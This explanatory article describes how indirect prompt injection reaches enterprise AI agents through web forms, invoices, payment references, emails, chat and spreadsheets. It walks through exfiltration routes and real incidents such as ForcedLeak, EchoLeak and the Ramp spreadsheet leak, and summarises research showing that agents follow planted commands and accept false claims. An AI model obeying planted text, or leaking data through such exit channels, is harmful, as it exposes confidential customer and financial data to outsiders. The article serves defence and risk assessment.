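# Protecting CRM, financial and internal message data from crafted inputs to enterprise AI agents

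## What enterprise agents read and how outsiders' text reaches them

An enterprise agent is a language model connected to a company's systems through tools that let it look up information and take actions. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* that the model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The software works through the programming interfaces of products the company already uses, such as Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat. Companies can now buy such agents ready-made. Tredger (2026), in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*, lists seven that Salesforce released in September 2026, including one for inbound sales enquiries, which a buyer connects to its existing customer data.

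Enterprise agents read a lot of data that a company keeps from most people, such as what each customer pays, which deals are in doubt, and what staff write to one another. They also read text written by outsiders, such as sales enquiries and support tickets. If that text can change what an agent does, the outsider who wrote it may be able to obtain data that no one at the company would have shown them.

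### From the question to the answer

A hypothetical company with 300 staff has one agent, which can read enquiries from the company's website, 12,000 customer account records, invoices and staff chat. Each morning an employee asks the agent to summarise the new enquiries.

When the request arrives, the agent's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (here, the company). Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the employee's message and some of the earlier conversation. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* describes this process for agents made with the older Agentforce builder. The software first matches the request to a "subagent", a bundle of instructions and actions for one kind of job. It then adds that bundle to the prompt with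 the user's message and, typically, the last six turns of the conversation.

The model now produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to a connected system. For the morning summary, the first tool call would request all enquiries since the previous day. The model cannot open the database, so the software runs the query under the access rights the company has given the agent and adds the results to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. It may make a second call, for instance to check whether an enquirer's firm is already among the 12,000 accounts, which adds an account record to the context. The loop ends when the model writes its summary. Agentforce finally checks whether the draft is based on the material supplied and follows the subagent's instructions. If the draft fails, the agent tries again, and if it still fails, it sends a standard message that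 it is unable to help.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, does its first lookup before the model runs. In this step, which Microsoft calls grounding, the software searches the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user is allowed to open, adds what it finds to the user's prompt, and sends the combined text to the model. Looking up text and placing it in the context is generally called retrieval. In both designs, the model works from a single body of text with several authors. At the example company, these are the operator, the employee, the employee's colleagues and whoever filled in the web form overnight.

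Much of what enterprise agents read comes from a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database in which a company tracks its dealings with customers. Salesforce compares its own to a spreadsheet in which each object is a tab, each record a row and each field a column. Accounts are the companies that the business deals with, and contacts are the people who work there. Leads are possible customers whom nobody has yet assessed, and opportunities are the potential sales that leads can become. Because the records link to one another, a query about one person can lead to their employer and its deals. Sensitive and harmless fields often share a record. In the simulated companies that Sadon and colleagues built for their tests, every account had a renewal risk score, a number between 0 and 1 rating the risk that the customer would not renew. The score was confidential to the account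 team but was stored alongside the facts that an agent needed to answer the customer's questions.

### How a stranger's words get in

The most direct way for outsiders to get text into a CRM system is through a form on the company's website. Salesforce's version, called web-to-lead, automatically stores the details a visitor enters as a new lead record, with a limit of 500 a day. Rules can then score the lead and pass it to a salesperson. No employee has to read the text before it becomes a record. The record is stored in the same table as leads that staff entered by hand, so a query for new leads returns both.

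Sadon and colleagues point out that people can also leave text for an agent to find in support tickets, Slack channels and shared documents, and some of those people are employees. Untrusted text is therefore any text in the agent's context that someone without authority over the agent could have written, whether or not that person is an outsider. A message in the staff chat qualifies, since a colleague in another department has no authority to direct the agent that reads it.

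Prompt injection is the use of such text to change what a model does. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Many people now use the term for talking a model into saying something embarrassing, which Willison calls jailbreaking. He thinks this confusion is harmful because developers who equate the two conclude that the problem belongs to the model's maker.

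In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. This was the usual assumption until *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user places text in data that the model is likely to retrieve. The victim makes an ordinary request, the software fetches the planted text, and the text steers the model. The paper classifies these attacks by how the text arrives. It can sit on a web page until a search retrieves it, come by email to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or be pasted in by a user who has been tricked. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built for the purpose, but they did not measure how often the attacks work. They also described the case that matters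 most to a company, an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a system that scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV that the model treats as an order to approve it. Planted text need not look like an order. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tests, a customer's comment on a support ticket falsely stated that the company had already approved a 20% credit. An agent that relied on the comment would promise the customer money that the staff had refused. A screening tool that looks for commands would find little to flag in such a statement.

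### Borrowed authority

An injection gives the attacker no access rights. The person who fills in the example company's web form still cannot open account records, but needs only to influence how the agent uses its own ability to open them.

Security engineers knew this arrangement long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records. Each component worked as its designers intended.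 Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. He favoured passing the authority along with the file name, so that users could direct output only to places where they were allowed to write.

David C extends Hardy's idea to language models, arguing that they are a worse case, an "inherently confusable deputy". Unlike a compiler, which engineers can repair, a model has no dependable boundary between the operator's instructions and the other text in its context. On this view, a company can reduce the risk but not remove it. When deciding which tools to connect, the company should therefore imagine an attacker using them directly and ask whether it could accept the result.

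Willison argues that an injection can lead to data theft only when one agent has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The example company has private data in its accounts and invoices, and untrusted content arrives through its web form. The third condition, an exit channel, is easier to overlook. It is any route by which data can leave through the agent, and Willison includes any web request, such as loading an image, and even a link offered to the user to click. An agent that cannot send email may therefore still leak data through the page on which the employee reads the summary.

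Removing any one of the three conditions is enough to stop this kind of theft, although an agent without an exit can still write a false summary or, if it has the rights, spoil a record. The conditions are hard to keep apart in practice because a single tool often supplies more than one. A mailbox connection gives the agent both private data and strangers' text, and if it can also send mail, it supplies all three. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people demonstrated such theft between April 2023 and June 2025, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, found the same three conditions in a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, since fixed. ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, also combined them.

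### The controls and what enforces them

A data-protection control is anything meant to keep data from the wrong reader. Companies had most of the controls below before they had agents. The last column matters most here because an injection acts on the model. A control that ordinary code enforces still works after an injection has changed the model's behavior, but one that depends on the model's compliance may fail.

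| Control | What it does | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Determine which kinds of record, and which individual records, an account may open or change | Code |
| Field-level security | Hides single fields within records that the account may otherwise open | Code |
| Sensitivity labels | Mark a file or email as, say, confidential, and can attach encryption and limits on copying | Code, in systems that recognise the label |
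| Data loss prevention | Blocks the processing or sending of content that carries certain labels or matches certain patterns, such as card numbers | Code, if it detects the content |
| Masking | Replaces personal details with placeholders before text goes to the model | Code, if it detects the details |
| Confidentiality rules in the prompt | Instruct the model, in words, what it must not disclose | The model's compliance |
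| Input filters | Screen incoming text for injections and block what they catch | Code does the blocking, but often a second model does the judging |
| Allow-lists | Name the only destinations or actions permitted | Code |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person confirms it | Code does the holding, and a person has to notice the problem |

Code enforces a rule exactly as someone configured it, even if the rule is wrong. Salesforce's *Overview of Data Security* gives the example of a salary field that recruiters can see and interviewers cannot. An agent working with an interviewer's rights would never receive the salary, even if planted text told it to retrieve it, but an agent with a recruiter's rights would pass the permission check and receive it every time. The check can also cover too few people. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel, checks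 the rights of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. Microsoft warns that its answer may therefore summarise a file that some of its readers cannot open.

Labels and data loss prevention rules work only where the software applies them. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator writes a rule that stops Copilot from accepting a prompt containing a debit card number. A rule can also stop Copilot from summarising files with a given label, though Copilot may still show the user a link to the file. But Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, and its chat product does not apply labels on data brought in from outside systems through connectors. If the example company kept its staff chat in Teams, labelling the chat confidential would not restrict an agent built on Copilot.

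Masking hides a customer's name from the model and the firm that runs it, but not from whoever receives the answer. The software replaces the name with a numbered placeholder, sends the text to the model, and restores the name in the answer, as Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes. It can also make mistakes, such as taking a ten-digit order number for a telephone number. A buyer may also wrongly assume that masking is on. According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, the company switched it off for Agentforce agents because it slowed them down and hid details they needed for their work.

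An allow-list relies less on detecting attacks. PromptArmor, a security firm, describes the one for Agentforce, where an administrator must explicitly add each external web address that agents may output. The list must be short, and every address on it must be trustworthy.

Confidentiality rules in the prompt are the easiest control to write and the only one in the table that depends entirely on the model. Salesforce acknowledges in its own guide that instructions become part of the prompt, that their effect can vary from one run to the next, and that they "do not replace the need for coded business rules". The same product offers a coded filter that removes actions from the model's choices until a condition is met, such as the customer proving their identity. A prompt instruction to verify the customer first has the same aim, but the payment action remains available to the model while it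 reads whatever the customer has written.

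## Why a model follows instructions found in a record

A language model reads the operator's rules, the employee's request and the contents of a customer record as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software labels each part to show where it came from, and developers train models to give some labels more authority than others. An injection can succeed when the model gives text under a low-ranking label the authority of a higher one.

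### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

The labels are called roles. At the example company, the system prompt has the system role, the employee's request has the user role, and the enquiries the software fetches have the tool role. The model's answers have the assistant role, and many models have another role for the reasoning they write before answering. Roles began as a formatting trick. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that an early model might respond to a question with another question, so people wrote their prompts as dialogues to get an answer. Chat products later inserted the labels automatically, and developers came to rely on them for security.

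Outsiders cannot easily forge the real role labels. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that software marks the start and end of each message with special tokens that only it can insert. If someone types the same characters into a web form, the software turns them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by finding the nearest special token before it and the role name beside that token. Edelman and colleagues say a network with only two layers could do this, and large models have dozens. However, a model may not have learned to rely on these labels.

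Early chat models learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to ignore. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's system messages first, the user's messages second and tool output last. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that this training improved resistance to prompt injection, including kinds of attack not seen in training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, draws a similar ranking from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. Under that ranking, an email, a web page or a tool result has no authority, even when it is worded as a command.

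Under this rule, a website enquiry should never redirect the agent. But a model learns the hierarchy from examples, and no separate program discards commands that arrive under the wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how the surrounding software can also cause the failure by placing untrusted text too high in the hierarchy, even if the model applies the hierarchy correctly.

### Two ways to ignore a planted command

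Suppose an enquiry contains a command to send account data elsewhere, and the agent ignores it. Ye and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe two possible reasons. One is role perception, in which the model identifies the command as part of tool output, which therefore has no authority. The other is attack memorisation, in which the model identifies the command as similar to attacks it was trained on.

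Only role perception should protect against new attacks. A command in an enquiry has the tool label however it is worded, so a model that relies on the label has the same reason to ignore every version. If a model instead relies on resemblance to known attacks, it may miss a version that looks different enough, and an attacker can keep rewording the command until one works. Ye and colleagues think current models depend mostly on memorisation, citing models that scored almost perfectly on fixed tests but failed nearly every time against people who revised their attacks.

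Memorisation can also get in the way of legitimate work. A model that has learned to distrust uploads, to use Ye and colleagues' example, will also distrust the uploads its user wants. At the example company, an agent that refused every request to send out customer data would also refuse when a salesperson asked it to email a customer their own invoice.

Both processes end with the model ignoring the command, so its behavior alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. Ye and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure role perception inside the model.

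### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that would detect only the effect of role tags, their name for the labels. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data because user messages have user tags and also read like requests, so a probe could learn to detect either.

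They instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the tags of five different roles, which gave about 1,250 sequences. Because the wording was identical across the five versions, the probe could learn only from how the tags changed the activations. The trained probe gives each token a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness", or P(user | *h*), where *h* is the token's activations, and the probability of the tool role "Toolness".

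Their first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, while the user's and assistant's text scored 5% or less. The researchers then removed all the tags. A probe trained only on the effect of tags should have had nothing left to detect, but the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for the user role. They concluded that the model has the same internal signal for text tagged as reasoning and text that merely sounds like reasoning, and that style outweighs tags when they conflict.

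The conflict is slightly different for a CRM agent, because text that reads like a user's message arrives from a tool. Ye and colleagues tested this with messages from 200 real conversations on four open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B). With the correct user tags, average Userness was between 84% and almost 100%. With tool tags, it should have dropped close to zero but stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never reached 20%. Website enquiries are likely to score high on Userness too, since people write them to ask for something.

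Userness matters for security only if it affects what an agent does. To test whether it does, the researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarise and a working folder that contained a file of simulated passwords. The page included a command to upload the file. The researchers kept the command the same but placed it inside 212 different surrounding texts. Some of these attributed the command to a user or to another role, and others gave no hint of a source. The researchers combined these texts with ten Wikipedia articles and sampled 1,000 attempts. They measured the Userness of the command alone, before the model produced any output.

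The agent tried to send out the file in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Every attempt used the same command, so the increase cannot be due to some commands looking more suspicious than others. Even among the texts that attributed the command to a user, those with higher Userness succeeded more often, so the measure captures more than the attribution.

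The experiment does not rule out that something else about the surrounding text raised both Userness and success, and its 1,000 attempts involved only one small model and one task. The paper's forged-reasoning attack, which passes off text as the model's own thinking, provides better evidence of cause. It mostly failed once the researchers kept the argument but removed the stylistic resemblance to the model's thinking. The researchers could not use probes on closed models because probes need access to a model's activations.

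### What later studies add

Willison (2026) and the security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, gave favourable early replies but added no tests. In the main follow-up, Edelman and colleagues find that style is only part of the explanation, and that models also use structure, meaning whatever appears to mark the beginning and end of a message.

The researchers gave models conversations in which either the content or the structure misrepresented the speaker, and asked them whether a passage came from a tool. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. In one set of agent tests, planted requests that combined both kinds of cue succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tests used tasks that the models would readily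 do for a user, and the tools returned text without cleaning it.

Edelman and colleagues also offer a reason why models learn unreliable cues when a reliable one is available. In ordinary training conversations the label, structure and style all agree, so a model can get the right answer by using any of them, and nothing in the training favours the label. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content, it handled new examples of misleading content well, but its accuracy against misleading structure was at most 36%. Training against misleading structure gave no protection against misleading content. The model had learned to resist a type of attack rather than just memorising individual examples, but it had still not learned to rely on the label.

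Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, came closest to a replication. They adapted the role probes to measure how much planted text resembled system messages, and ran them on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes reached 0.82 on the Qwen model and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for unsuccessful ones. Role confusion was thus associated with success here too, but a measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from its trusted instruction tracked success more closely, reaching 0.95 and 0.89.

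A model that recognises an attack does not always defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for smaller and older models. The researchers presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role that had held in its training data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the distinction was readable in layers where editing it never changed which tool the model chose. In later layers, the same kind of edit changed 82% to 98% of the choices.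 A model can therefore encode that a passage is only data without that information controlling its next action. All the commands in this test arrived in user messages, so the result does not contradict Ye and colleagues' finding about tags.

### Where in a chain of tool calls the text appears

An agent that makes several tool calls may encounter planted text early, late or never. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested injected text at different points in 20 office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. Rashidi placed the text in the result of one of the first five tool calls, with 20 trials for each position.

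| Position of the injected text | Trials in which the agent reached it | Trials in which the agent followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the probability that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the probability that it follows the text once it has reached it. This is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for the first position and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 for the second. The rate fell mostly because agents finished their task before reaching the text. No task called for more than three tools, so agents rarely made a fourth or fifth call. Agents that did reach the text also followed it less often at later positions, but seven or fewer reached it at each of these positions, so this could be chance. Changing the maximum number of turns made almost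 no difference.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected text in the same tasks. But in 9 of the 20 trials with the text in the first position, it called no tools and so never saw the text. A low attack success rate can mean that an agent resists planted commands or that it does little work, and a buyer comparing agents should check which is true.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks averaging about 16 steps. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent read the injected text earlier in the task, and also when tools returned free-form text rather than structured data.

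The example company's morning summary begins by fetching the enquiries, so anything planted in the web form arrives in the first tool result. Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first result would have covered 12 of the 18 successful attacks, but warns that an attacker who can write to a later source would get around this defence.

### The morning request, step by step

Suppose an outsider fills in the example company's web form overnight and includes a command meant for the agent. An override would then happen as follows.

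1. The CRM system stores the form as a new lead, alongside the genuine enquiries.
2. The employee asks for the usual summary. The software assembles the context, including a system prompt with a rule against disclosing account data.
3. The model calls for all enquiries since the previous day. The software confirms that the agent may read leads, runs the query and adds the results to the context under the tool role.
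4. The model runs again on the longer text. If it now treats the planted command as though the employee had given it, its next tool call serves the outsider. It asks for the account records of several large customers.
5. The software confirms that the agent may read accounts and returns the records.
6. The model produces an output containing data from those records. If that output can reach an exit channel, the data can leave the company.

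Both queries pass their permission checks, and both checks work correctly. The agent normally reads account records to find out whether an enquirer is already a customer, but after the override it reads them for the outsider. The software compares the agent's rights with the records requested and has no information about the purpose of the request. The operating system in Hardy's example likewise had no information about whose purpose the compiler was serving.

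The employee may not notice anything either. In one of Rashidi's successful attacks, the agent both carried out the planted action and completed the user's task. At the example company, the employee could receive an accurate summary of the morning's enquiries while the agent did what the outsider wanted.

The override happens at step 4, inside the model, and how often it happens depends on the model and the attack. The company has more direct control over the other steps, because it decides who can write to the records, which records the agent can read, and where the agent's output can go.

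### Why a prompt rule can lose when a permission holds

The system prompt in step 2 already contained a rule against disclosing account data. Both the rule and the planted command are text in the context. The hierarchy gives the rule priority, but the model has to apply that priority itself, using the same unreliable judgment of where each piece of text came from.

Operators' rules often lose to conflicting instructions even without an attacker. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted one another, for example about where to save a file or which tool to call first. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position and role. An operator's rule at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss models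 it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted at all.

Putting a rule in the system prompt does not guarantee it priority, even though system messages are meant to outrank user messages. Laddha and colleagues placed the same operator rule either in the system message or in an ordinary user message with a line naming the operator as its source. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, models followed the rule over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the system message. This held for all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points. The models also rarely reported the conflict; by the researchers' keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions mentioned or hinted at it. The study used harmless conflicts and open models, so its figures do not predict how often a confidentiality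 rule would fail against an attack on a commercial agent.

A long system prompt may further weaken a confidentiality rule placed near its end. When Ye and colleagues applied their probes to system prompts, text registered less strongly as system text the further it was from the beginning. Adding more system tags did not help.

Instructions in the model's context don't affect a database permission, because the database enforces it without reading that context. If the company removed the agent's access to customers' renewal prices, a planted command might still make the model query them, but the query would return no prices.

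A permission applies to every use of the data. If the company lets the agent read customers' names for the summary, the agent can also read them when an outsider's command prompts the query. Permissions therefore protect only the data that the agent does not need, and a prompt rule is a weak safeguard for the rest.

### Commands and false facts

Planted text can also mislead an agent with a false statement, like the support-ticket comment about an approved credit in Sadon and colleagues' test. At the example company, an enquirer might falsely write that their firm has already signed a contract, and the agent might state this as fact in the summary.

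The instruction hierarchy offers little help here. It requires models to treat tool output as information, never as instructions, and an agent that accepts the comment as true is still following that rule. A model with perfect role perception could correctly identify a support ticket as the source of the claim and still accept it. The model also needs to determine whether the person who wrote the ticket was in a position to make that claim.

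Such claims can easily sway models. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note described as coming from a verified source supported the wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of the eight models tested, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct. Answering trivia is very different from handling customer credits, but the experiment suggests that a claim to be reliable can influence a model even when nothing supports it.

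An attacker can also combine a command with a false statement. Some of the texts that Ye and colleagues placed around their upload command falsely stated that it came from the user.

Planted commands and false facts call for different defences. The company can defend against a planted command by limiting what the agent can do. To catch a false fact, the agent or a person has to check it against a record that an outsider could not have written, such as a credit approval that only finance staff can enter. The company therefore has to know who can write to each field the agent reads.

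## Tracing who can write to the data an agent reads

Before setting any other control, a company can find where outsiders' text reaches its agent by making a table with a row for each source the agent reads. The columns list the source, everyone who can write to it, and every exit channel open while the agent reads it. A row is dangerous if anyone without authority over the agent can write to the source and at least one exit channel is open. This is true even if the source contains no private data, because planted text can make the agent fetch that data from elsewhere.

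### Filling in the columns

The list of sources should come from the agent's tools and permissions, since its job description may leave out things it can read. A single system may need several rows if different people can write to different parts of it. In a customer's account record, perhaps only finance staff can enter a credit approval, while the notes field holds text that salespeople have pasted from the customer's emails.

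To fill in the second column, the company needs to know who wrote the text, and the system may not record that. A CRM record created through a web form may list the form's software as its creator. If an accountant forwards a supplier's invoice, the accountant is the sender of the email, but the supplier wrote the invoice.

The third column depends on what the agent can do while the text is in its context, including which links and images it can put in its answers. The context includes earlier turns of the conversation, so an email tool that becomes available two turns after the agent reads the text also belongs in the column.

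A diagram makes gaps easier to spot. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, starts with a map of a system's data stores, processes and outside parties. The map also marks trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parties that the company trusts to different degrees. Every line that crosses a boundary on its way to the agent should appear in the second column, and every line that crosses one on its way out in the third.

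### CRM records

Anyone on the internet can fill in a web form, which was the entry point for ForcedLeak in Agentforce. Anyone with the support address can email it, and an agent that handles support has to read what arrives. The customer writes half of a chat transcript, and the software may save the whole transcript to the customer's record.

When a salesperson turns a CRM lead into an account, details that a visitor typed into a web form can move to the new record. Staff may then treat the account as internal data, although a stranger wrote part of it.

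Untrusted text can also leave the system where it was entered. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists exports from CRM, ticketing and personnel systems among the likely sources of untrusted text in spreadsheets, because customers, suppliers or job candidates can edit some of the fields. An employee who opens such an export sees a file that a colleague produced.

### Financial data

Finance records look more internal than a support inbox, but suppliers and payers write some of the text in them.

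Supplier invoices are an obvious example of agent input written by outsiders. Business Central, Microsoft's accounting product, has an agent that turns invoices into draft entries for a company's books. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent monitors a mailbox and processes any email with a PDF attachment, within limits on size and number. Microsoft recommends keeping the mailbox internal and not giving suppliers the address, so that employees review each invoice first. This reduces the number of people who can reach the agent directly, but outsiders still write the invoices it reads.

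Invoice text can also end up in the company's own records. If the agent cannot match an invoice to a known supplier, a supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record, and the agent fills in as many fields as it can from the invoice. Business Central blocks the new supplier until a person approves it. Reviewers usually call the supplier to confirm its bank details, and may not look for text aimed at an agent. Once they approve the record, any other agent that reads the supplier list will read what the supplier wrote.

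Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent with its own user identity and permissions set by an administrator. A person must approve each invoice before it becomes final, which limits what a malicious invoice can change in the accounts. The data a malicious invoice could expose depends on the agent's permissions and exit channels. Microsoft tested the agent with malicious invoices, but the FAQ gives no attack success rate.

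Payment references are easier to overlook. A reference is the short text that a payer attaches to a bank transfer, so anyone who can pay the company can write one. Blue41, a security firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant in a European bank's app by planting text in the description of a transfer worth a cent or two. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a false request to log in again.

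The bank's filters missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data. The firm and the bank discussed several fixes, such as withholding fields the assistant did not need and restricting links in its answers, and then confirmed that the bank's changes worked. The test demonstrated only phishing, but an attacker could have used the same entry point to try to steal data.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the assistant at the security firm's own business bank. Text in a supplier's invoice or in payment references could cause code to run in the customer's logged-in banking session. The bank's page did not encode the assistant's answers, a step that makes the browser display any code in them as plain text. It also had no content security policy, which limits where a page may load code from and send data. The firm used the flaw only to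 retrieve the user's email address, but judged that the bank's extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

The attack worked even though payment references allow only 140 characters from a restricted set. However, the evidence is stronger for the invoice, because in the payment demonstration the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own request to the assistant. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank fixed it two days later, and in a quick retest the page encoded the assistant's answers.

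The bank first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. That would have been correct if only the user's text reached the assistant. An inventory of who could write to the data the assistant read would also have listed every supplier and payer.

Employees write expense notes, but the attached receipts contain text from merchants. Both count as untrusted text, as do messages in the staff chat.

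### A leak from a finance spreadsheet

A single spreadsheet can hold both private figures and imported text. It can also provide a way to send data out, because some formulas fetch content from a web address and an agent that can write formulas may be able to use them for this. Outsiders' text can arrive in exports from other systems, and PromptArmor also names industry benchmarks, suppliers' templates and tools that turn incoming emails into rows as sources.

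PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports a leak of this kind in a spreadsheet agent from Ramp, a finance software company. In the test, a user had a confidential financial model open and imported industry growth statistics from an outside source into another tab, where the imported data included planted text that was hidden from view. When the user asked the agent to compare the company with its industry, the agent inserted a formula that sent confidential figures to an outside server.

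The agent did not need the user's approval to insert formulas that contacted outside servers. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. Two days later, Ramp said it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor does not describe what Ramp changed.

Approval helps only if people can see what they are approving. PromptArmor had found almost the same risk in Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet agent, which did ask users to approve its edits. The approval prompt did not show the formula, so users could not judge it. Anthropic now displays a red warning with the full formula whenever the agent is about to insert one that can cause network traffic. Users still have to recognise that the address in the formula is suspicious.

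Excel itself has also had a flaw of this kind. According to an advisory from Microsoft (2026), Excel failed to make input safe before including it in a generated page, so an attacker could have made Copilot's agent mode send data out without a click from the user. Microsoft published the advisory and a fix on 10 March and knew of no exploitation at the time.

### Internal messages

Outsiders write much of the email in employees' inboxes. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw, since fixed, in the AI assistant of the email app Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an outsider's online form. Some of those emails contained financial, legal or medical information. The app could load images only from an allow-list of addresses, but the list included a Google domain where anyone can create a form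 that stores submitted data. For the third column, an allowed domain therefore counts as a way to send data to anyone who can collect it there.

People outside the company can also write to staff chat. If the company shares a channel with a customer or supplier, that firm's employees can post in it, and guests can post in any channel they have been added to. Software may also copy support tickets and form entries into a channel. The company should take the list of members from the chat system's settings, because employees who added a guest for one project may have forgotten doing so.

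Calendar invitations also carry text from their senders. Depending on the settings, an outsider's invitation may appear in an employee's calendar before the employee accepts it. An agent that prepares the day's schedule would then read the invitation's title and description.

### Whether the agent finds the planted text

Planted text has no effect unless it reaches the agent's context. It always does in the example company's morning summary, because the query returns every new enquiry. With a large mailbox, the software typically returns only the few messages that best match the request, so a planted email must be among them.

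In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often planted text wins this competition. They used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, on subjects including finance, medicine and news. They searched each collection with embedding models, which convert documents and questions into lists of numbers. The software returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

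Ordinary planted text never appeared in the top five results. When the researchers tuned the text to match the question, it appeared there for 94.1% of questions on average. The rate was 100% in five of the collections and lowest, 74%, in the largest.

How closely the genuine documents matched the question mattered more than the size of the collection, which did not predict the result. Tuned text succeeded for 99.8% of questions in a collection of 5.4 million documents, but for 77.5% in one of 87,000. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

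The researchers then tested complete agents on real email from Enron, the energy trading company. They chose the mailbox of one user with more than 50 sent and received emails, and had a model write ten questions based on it. Most were about routine trading-desk work, such as how to confirm deals with brokers or correct errors in deal entries. The researchers planted one email for each question. The agents often reworded the question before searching, which could have weakened the match, but the tuned email still reached the top five search results at least 98% of the time.

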